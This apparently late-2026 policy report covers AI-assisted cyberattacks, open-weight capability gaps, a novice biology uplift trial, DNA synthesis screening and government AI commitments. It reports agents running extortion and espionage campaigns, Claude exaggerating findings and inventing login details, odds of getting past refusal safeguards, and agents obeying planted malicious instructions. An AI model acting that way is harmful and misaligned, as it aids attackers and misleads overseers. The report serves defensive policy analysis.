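The clearest early cases date from 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes criminals using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in an extortion campaign. They targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. In a separate case, someone with only basic coding skills used Claude to create ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals.

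The ransomware case is better evidence of uplift, because the seller probably could not have written the product alone. The buyers may have gained less, since criminals were selling ready-made ransomware long before chatbots existed.

A year later, criminals were handing more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data from large companies. They broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, according to IT Masters Mag's *Hackers usan AI Claude para ciberataques*. In another attack, a suspected member collected login data linked to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did almost all the work.

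Faster attacks may be the most important change for defenders. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full administrative control in less than three hours. At that speed, even if a company's software raises an alarm immediately at two in the morning, the attacker could have full control before anyone reads it at nine.

Suspected ShinyHunters members also breached an airline and gained access to an energy company's systems. That access doesn't mean they could control a power station, and a gang that sells stolen data gains nothing from a blackout, but criminals can stop an essential service without meaning to. In 2021, a ransomware gang that didn't depend on any of these models got into Colonial Pipeline's office computers, and the company shut down one of the largest fuel pipelines in the United States for several days.

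Most of the evidence about these AI-assisted cases comes from Anthropic, which can see what happens on its own service but often has to infer what happens afterwards. It also can't see criminals who use another company's model or run one themselves.

### What states have done

The best-known AI-run attack involved a state. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to Chinese government hackers, a group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, but said Claude had also exaggerated its findings and invented some login details, so the human operators had to check its results.

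Anthropic's September 2026 report includes another probable state case. A group whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence, used AI at nearly every stage of operations against Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). North Koreans who used Claude to get remote jobs under false identities are harder to classify, because the offence is ordinary fraud but the wages help fund their government.

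These cases, like the Houthis' rocket software, are a poor guide to what a terrorist cell could do. Official forecasts can also blur the distinction between states and other attackers. In November 2026, the NCSC said an attack on British critical infrastructure using AI-powered ransomware was "highly likely" by 2028, but named China as the actor best placed to use AI against such targets, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Ransomware is mainly a criminal business, whereas a government such as China's may want to cause disruption for strategic reasons.

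### How a restricted capability reaches others

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public (Airbus Protect, 2026). This kept the capability exclusive for only a few weeks before GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step attack. UK AISI took that result as a sign that the advance was not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

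GPT-5.5 at least had its developer's safeguards and monitoring, but users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it unmonitored on a private server. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February on the short tasks and the best from November 2025 on the ranges. The institute estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

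If that gap held, a capability restricted in April 2026 would be available in an open-weight model between August and November 2026:

- April + 4 months = August 2026
- April + 7 months = November 2026

Both dates had passed by early December, but that doesn't mean an open-weight model had caught up. In June, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 of the 32-step attack and then stalled. To match Mythos Preview by November, an open-weight model would have needed to complete the other 21 steps after only five more months of development. UK AISI warned that its comparison could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. It planned to test Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, which would be a better way to check whether open-weight models had caught up than counting months.

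Several things could widen the gap:

- Chip controls might slow Chinese developers, especially if each new advance takes much more computing power.
- A developer might decide not to publish its best weights, for commercial or safety reasons.
- Competitors can't easily distil a model that only vetted partners can use.

Distillation could also narrow the gap, because models nearly as capable are sold to the public. Anthropic says it traced 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times the number it reported in February for three other Chinese developers combined. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect that GLM-5.2 was partly distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They have not proved it, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not comment.

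The figure also depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a gap of about six months. That comparison covers general ability as well as hacking. The NCSC uses a gap of 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

The price of using AI models will deter few attackers. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models. The safeguards on the open-weight models hardly interfered with the tests. Some criminals don't need to wait for open weights, since ShinyHunters members used access keys stolen from other customers of AI services.

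### Whether defenders can use the time

Early access gives defenders a few months to look for flaws with a better model than most attackers have. Repairing the flaws is the hard part, because someone has to write a fix, test it, and persuade every organisation that uses the software to install it. Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

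AI can speed up the search for software flaws. In an August 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams built systems that searched software for 70 planted flaws. Together they found 54 and fixed 43, at an average cost of $152, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. Today's models would probably do better.

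Installing fixes takes longer, especially on old industrial equipment. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* says that some energy-sector systems were not designed to connect to the internet, and that older ones may be hard to update at all. The large US banks that repaired their software after the Mythos warnings had specialist staff and the Treasury's help. Small water companies and local hospitals have neither, so attackers who want to cause disruption can choose these weaker targets.

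The NCSC gives established advice: fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet, protect administrator accounts and keep tested backups. According to ITPro, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Closing off those routes would make an organisation safer from both human gangs and AI agents. The British government also plans to spend £70 million on a centre to find vulnerabilities and £60 million on starting a "National Cyber Shield", according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*.

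Governments can also waste some of the head start. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models cut Project Glasswing's partners off from Mythos 5 for two weeks. If open-weight models lag by four months, two weeks is about an eighth of the head start.

OpenAI has tried to give defenders an advantage by giving users different levels of access to the same model. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of approved testers can use its full cyber functions. OpenAI says the model refuses 91.5 percent of test requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

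That is a large improvement, but someone with ten independent tries would still have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one past a model that refuses 91.5 percent of the time:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

But an attacker would need many useful answers in a row to succeed, and each refusal gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. The safeguards should therefore work better against a long, AI-run attack than against someone who needs help with a single step.

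The same restrictions can hold back defenders. At $168 a run, even a small company could afford to have GPT-6.2 Astra attack the company's own network and report the weaknesses, but the public version may refuse. OpenAI could approve more defenders, but it might then also approve an attacker using a real company's borrowed or stolen identity. If open-weight models catch up in 2027, attackers will no longer need OpenAI's approval, and there will be less reason to withhold these capabilities from defenders such as a hospital's security team.

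## AI and biological attacks by non-state actors

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on a computer, but a biological attack also requires materials and laboratory work. In the largest public laboratory trial so far, novices using mid-2025 AI models did about as well as novices using only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

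### Knowledge is only one barrier

An attacker has to learn what to do, obtain the materials, get access to suitable equipment, gain enough practical skill to make the work succeed, and keep all of it secret.

AI most obviously lowers the first barrier, knowledge. A chatbot can gather scattered information, explain it at the user's level and answer follow-up questions. It may also help with practical skill by suggesting why an experiment failed, but it can't supply materials or equipment. It could make secrecy easier, because the user doesn't have to ask a colleague who might become suspicious, or harder, because the company that runs the chatbot may notice a pattern in the questions.

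Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker had a one-in-five chance of getting past each of these five barriers, and that the chances were independent. The chance of getting past all five would be:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100

If AI removed the knowledge barrier completely and changed nothing else, the chance would be:

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625

The attacker would still almost certainly fail, but the danger would be five times as great. Sceptics tend to stress the low chance of success and worried experts the increase in danger, so much of their disagreement is about whether AI also lowers the other barriers.

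Past attacks suggest those other barriers matter a lot. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its biological attacks apparently killed no one. In 2001, letters containing a deadly bacterium infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, he had access and experience that most terrorists lack.

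### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with practical work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

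The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 had ordinary internet access, including YouTube and Wikipedia. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff set goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

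The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

- With AI: 4 of 77, or 5.2 percent
- With the internet alone: 5 of 76, or 6.6 percent

This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people perform worse, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants could account for a difference this small.

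The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. All of them overestimated how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

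The secondary results showed some signs of a benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

### What the interval allows

After the planned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

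For example, if 20 of 100 novices completed a task with the internet alone, the estimates would imply these numbers with AI:

- At a ratio of 0.74: about 15
- At a ratio of 1.42: about 28
- At a ratio of 2.62: about 52

The interval is therefore consistent with AI having slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helped at all is about 86 percent. Given these data, a fivefold gain on a typical task would be very surprising, at least for beginners using mid-2025 AI models.

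The ratio applies to a single laboratory task, not to an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The trial therefore didn't test whether AI helps someone obtain materials or avoid detection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main measure before the trial began, which would have made it hard to switch to a more favorable one later.

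Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. By a standard calculation, a repeat would need about 320 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. That is more than four times as many as in the 2025 trial.

### Why AI does so much better on paper

By contrast, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3.

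A model's test score doesn't measure how much it helps a beginner, so in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is about equal to the high end of the interval from the laboratory trial. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but AI clearly helped much more with the computer problems than with laboratory work.

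Part of the reason is that, unlike someone taking a written test, someone in a laboratory still has to do the work after getting a correct answer. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts usually write the questions for such tests, in precise technical language. A beginner may ask a vague question and fail to notice that the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so even on written tests, people weren't making full use of the models.

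Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have noticed AI's limits. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

### Whether lack of skill will keep protecting us

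Sceptics see the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice, is a strong barrier. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND have challenged this reading. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

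According to the original analysis, 56 participants had asked for the correct materials, but only 12 went on to finish the task. This made practical skill look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage therefore depends on whom we count:

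- Everyone who had asked for the correct materials: 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21 percent
- Everyone with a workable plan: 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41 percent

Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 31 failed because their plan could not have worked. The other 29 had a workable plan, but 17 of them failed because of poor technique, and 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Those 29 may have been more careful workers, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41 percent of the time even with a workable plan.

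Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it doesn't measure that uplift.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so governments shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. One result from the trial supports them. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, though experts had expected this to be hard to learn without a mentor. But the same novices mostly failed at the later tasks, and the trial gave them a safe, well-stocked laboratory that a terrorist would have to build or infiltrate.

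SecureBio's views aren't fully independent of the study by Zhang and colleagues, because SecureBio staff worked on it. Still, the worried experts have the better argument about the trial's age. CAISI rates the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an OpenAI model newer than any in the trial. General ability isn't the same as biological ability, but people can probably now download a model at least as helpful as those the novices used.

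The sceptics' case depends less on any one model. If Subrahmanian is right that few terrorists want to cause mass death, better advice from AI would matter mainly to those few.

### What the developers have concluded

AI developers decide how strongly to protect a model without waiting for laboratory trials. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. The company has applied this rating as a precaution since July 2025, beginning with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. At that time, OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could provide such help, but couldn't rule it out.

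Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers novel weapons that could cause far more harm than past catastrophes and would take a more expert team to develop. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached the first threshold but not the second.

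Anthropic's conclusion about known weapons is firmer than OpenAI's first precautionary rating, but neither means that anyone has made a weapon with AI's help. The 2025 trial does not show that OpenAI was wrong to be cautious, because it was too small to reliably detect a gain of 40 percent per task, which could count as meaningful help.

The companies are rating their own products and have conflicting incentives. A high rating obliges them to pay for stronger safeguards and makes them turn away some legitimate biologists, but it also advertises the model's capability. An independent laboratory trial of the same models would help check their ratings.

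The ratings matter mainly because they lead to safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers. The head of MI5 has warned about what unskilled attackers could learn if such safeguards failed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

The trial and the developers' ratings mainly concern general models that answer questions in words. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein shapes. Researchers use them to propose new proteins or predict the effects of changing a gene. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, reported that such models had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and could help treat bacterial infections.

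A chatbot can bring a beginner closer to the knowledge of trained people. A design tool could help an expert make something new, but a beginner might not know what to ask it for or how to test the result. This distinction roughly matches Anthropic's two thresholds, but it is becoming less clear as chatbots become able to operate specialised software for users.

Biological design tools are also harder to control by restricting chips. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a fairly small model can do this work if it has detailed biological data. A limit on computing power, such as the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would therefore miss many of these tools.

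Automation might eventually reduce the need for practical skill as well. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The ingredient cost of making a standard test protein fell about 40 percent, from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and few terrorists could get access to one like it.

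### How a supplier screens a DNA order

Biologists often order synthetic DNA online instead of making it themselves. Checking these orders is a defence against misuse that doesn't depend on which AI model a customer used, or on whether they used one at all. The same check applies to someone who learned what to order from a textbook. It has four steps:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they seem to have a legitimate reason to buy.
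2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. US rules call a worrying match a "sequence of concern".
3. If there is a match, the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many matches are innocent, since vaccine researchers need to study dangerous pathogens.
4. The supplier keeps a record of the order, which investigators can use later, and reports suspicions it can't resolve.

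In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some AI-redesigned sequences could get past the software that screens DNA orders in computer tests. The screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group with a shared screening procedure. Gammack, an executive of a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale. A company that skips screening may win the customer. Responsible suppliers are therefore asking for regulation, which would impose the same costs on their competitors.

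Screening also offers only partial protection, since an attacker might obtain biological material in other ways and a legitimate customer could later misuse what they bought. RAND recommends combining screening with limits on access to AI models, better detection of misuse, and preparations to respond to an attack.

### The US rules from 2024 to December 2026

US policy on screening synthetic nucleic acids grew out of a 2002 experiment in which scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. For most of that time, the government relied on advice. Guidance from the US health department, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that private companies check customers and keep records,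 but doesn't require them to do either.

The main changes since then are:

- 29 April 2024: The White House publishes OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), as President Biden's executive order on AI had directed. It makes buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal funding for life-science research.
- 5 May 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14292, which gives the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline falls on 3 August 2025.
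- July 2026: The Congressional Research Service still can't determine whether the office has done so, according to Legis1 (2026).
- 5 November 2026: The White House issues a replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months late.
- October 2027: The new policy is due to take full effect.

During the delay, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, on a government website, said that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Suppliers had to decide whether to invest in meeting standards that might soon change. The old framework was also due to become stricter in October 2026, with a new definition of risky sequences, according to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University.

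The new policy is considerably stronger. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

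The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy encourages manufacturers to take back older machines but doesn't require it.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One person's violation can count against their whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy, but their biosafety staff will have much more work.

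NIST may struggle to keep to the timetable. It has to write the standards, test the software and try to find weaknesses in suppliers' systems, all "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, notes that the government hasn't provided enough money for this. It quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verified compliance but doubts that NIST will get the funding it needs.

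As of December 2026, the policy is in place, but much of the system behind it hasn't been built. The policy's main limit will remain even after NIST has finished, because the rules apply only to people and institutions with federal research money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will choose to screen all their customers, which may be simpler than running two systems, but suppliers with no federally funded customers have much less reason to do so.

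A separate White House policy on high-risk life-science research, issued in July 2026, calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy concerns how researchers and institutions assess risky experiments, so it doesn't close the gap in DNA screening.

### Bills in Congress, and the position in Britain and the EU

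Congress could extend screening to the whole US market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The bill would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps in existing federal powers. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197.

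Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. It argues the law should cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, whoever the customer is. A future president would also find a law harder to undo than the November policy.

The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, together with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of US companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The mandate would put little burden on the AI companies because the DNA suppliers would do most of the work, but the suppliers' support suggests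 that they consider the burden manageable.

A California bill, AB 1864, would impose similar requirements within the state. Gammack welcomes it but would prefer a national law, because different rules in each state would be hard to administer.

Britain has relied on voluntary guidance, publishing screening recommendations for DNA suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In autumn 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up medical research and will work on preventing AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Its work could improve the evidence on how much AI helps people make such weapons, but the lab's creation doesn't require DNA suppliers to screen orders.

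The European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can bind suppliers.

Customers can get around national rules by ordering DNA from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could influence foreign suppliers without a treaty by making screening a condition of selling to US customers. The November policy does this only for federally funded buyers. A supplier that wants to sell to US universities will have a good reason to comply wherever it is based, but one that never sells to them can ignore the policy.

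## Which government commitments have been carried out

Some of the promises governments made in 2025 and 2026 about AI chips and AI-enabled attacks have become binding rules. Others, including most of what the United States and China agreed to, are still mainly public statements.

### How to judge a commitment

Six questions help show whether a government has kept a promise:

1. Is it specific enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened?
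2. Who is responsible?
3. Is there a deadline?
4. Did the government do what it said it would do?
5. Did that have the intended effect?
6. Has anyone checked, apart from the people who made the promise?

A government can carry out a commitment without achieving its purpose. For example, if the Commerce Department required location checks on every exported chip, it would have carried out the measure, but the checks would have worked only if fewer chips reached China as a result. That would be hard to show because nobody can count the chips already there.

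Vague commitments are the easiest to keep, since a single meeting can count as "exploring" an idea, and commitments without deadlines cannot be overdue. The table applies the six questions to eight commitments as they stood in early December 2026. The first four come from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, most without deadlines.

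| Commitment | Specific? | Who is responsible | Deadline | Done? | Known effect | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | No | Commerce, two White House offices | None | Partly, mostly by Nvidia | None shown | None known |
| Enforcement with intelligence agencies | Partly | Commerce | None | Unclear | More prosecutions, cause uncertain | Congress, in part |
| Testing of frontier models | Yes | CAISI | None | Yes, and continuing | Some flaws fixed | Very little |
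| Biosecurity | Yes | White House science office | August 2025, under a separate order | Policy issued late | Too early | Congressional Research Service, NTI |
| Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule | Partly | BIS | None | Yes, after 18 months | Too early | Anyone can read the rule |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Partly | Federal agencies and developers | None binding on developers | Partly | Unclear | None known |
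| White House Accord | Partly | Six companies | None known | Signed | None shown | Planned outside auditors |
| MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre | Partly | MI5 | None announced | Launch announced | Too early | None yet |

**Chip location.** The Action Plan told the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council to explore location checks with industry. Nvidia announced its location software five months later, and in November 2026 said it would make the software compulsory for foreign companies that rent out chips. The plan may have contributed to this, but Congress was also pressing Nvidia at the time. BIS has not made location checks a general condition of export. The Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, would order the Commerce Secretary to require some kind of check.

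Under the plan, Commerce was to lead a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce chip controls worldwide, and to expand end-use checks in countries with a high risk of diversion, especially where BIS has no officer. The government has charged 17 defendants in six investigations, but agents were already seizing smuggled chips in the first half of 2025, before the plan came out. Seven months after the plan's release, BIS had only 11 officers abroad. The government doesn't seem to have said whether the joint effort has its own staff or budget.

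The Megaspeed case is the best public test of this promise. If Bessent is right that four agencies wanted the company on the Entity List while Commerce held back, those agencies had shared enough information to agree that it was a threat, and Commerce, the only department with the power to act, caused the delay.

**Testing of frontier models.** CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. The Action Plan asked it to work with developers to test their frontier models and to assess models from rival countries.

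CAISI has done both. In September 2025 it reported that software agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. The same month, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Those fixes are a clearer effect than almost any other in the table.

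But CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model or postpone a release, and it publishes less about US models than about Chinese ones. Outsiders often learn its findings from the company it tested. For example, Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for the safeguards on Fable 5. A developer has little reason to announce a bad result, so the findings made public are probably more favorable than CAISI's findings as a whole.

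On biosecurity, the plan called for mandatory DNA screening by federally funded institutions, backed by enforcement rather than suppliers' own assurances. The White House policy of November 2026 requires this on paper, but it came 15 months late.

The plan also asked for a system that would let DNA suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The new policy requires certified suppliers to report flagged orders. This helps investigators but doesn't necessarily warn other suppliers, so a customer rejected by one supplier could place the same order with another.

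**Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule.** In May 2025 BIS said it would formally rescind the rule and issue a replacement later. In November 2026 it rescinded the rule and issued a new one. Whether the new rule counts as a replacement is debatable, because it has no controls on model weights and no national limits. The delay let Chinese companies keep renting advanced chips abroad for another 18 months.

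President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 left cooperation between the government and the developers of frontier models voluntary. Anthropic's promises later that month are the kind of cooperation a voluntary system needs, but the company made them while the Commerce Department was deciding whether to let it sell its best products, so they are weak evidence of whether developers would cooperate without such pressure. A list of the developers that have given the government early access, and to which models, would be better evidence.

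**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would regulate themselves. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No law enforces it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but it isn't clear that this is the oversight role.

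No signatory seems to have published an audit under the accord yet, which is unsurprising after ten weeks. It is easy to check whether each company has appointed an auditor, but it matters more what the auditor may see and whether anyone outside the company will read the report. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own procedures could give a clean report to a company with weak procedures.

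**MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre.** Sir Ken McCallum announced the centre in his October speech. LBC reports that it will be part of MI5 and work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI already tests what models can do. The new centre could add information that laboratory tests can't provide, such as which groups are trying to use the models and how far they have got.

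MI5 has not published targets for the centre, and most of its work will be secret. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is the obvious body to check whether the centre's assessments changed any decisions, because it oversees the agencies and can see classified material. Even a finding that a feared threat was small would be useful, because the government could then spend its money elsewhere.

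### The US-China "protocol" and what followed

In May 2026 Bessent announced a US-Chinese protocol on non-state actors. More than six months later, neither government had published one. Officials instead began a general dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents.

The May subject was still open for discussion in mid-September. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote Bessent as saying he was willing to discuss "shared risks" and expected talks with China to cover both open- and closed-weight models. Open-weight models matter here because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. China's foreign ministry sounded less worried that week, when it rejected US companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

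On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. These alerts would come after something had gone wrong, whereas the protocol he described in May was supposed to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them.

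Nikkei had reported that the American side would also ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, which would have been closer to the May promise. For example, a Chinese developer that noticed a gang using its model to attack hospitals could have warned American developers to look for the same gang. But Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists what the two presidents agreed later that week, does not include any agreement to share such information.

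Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc describes as the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Excluding the controls prevents the United States from trading them away for promises about safety. It also means China gets no concession on the issue it cares about most in return for cooperating.

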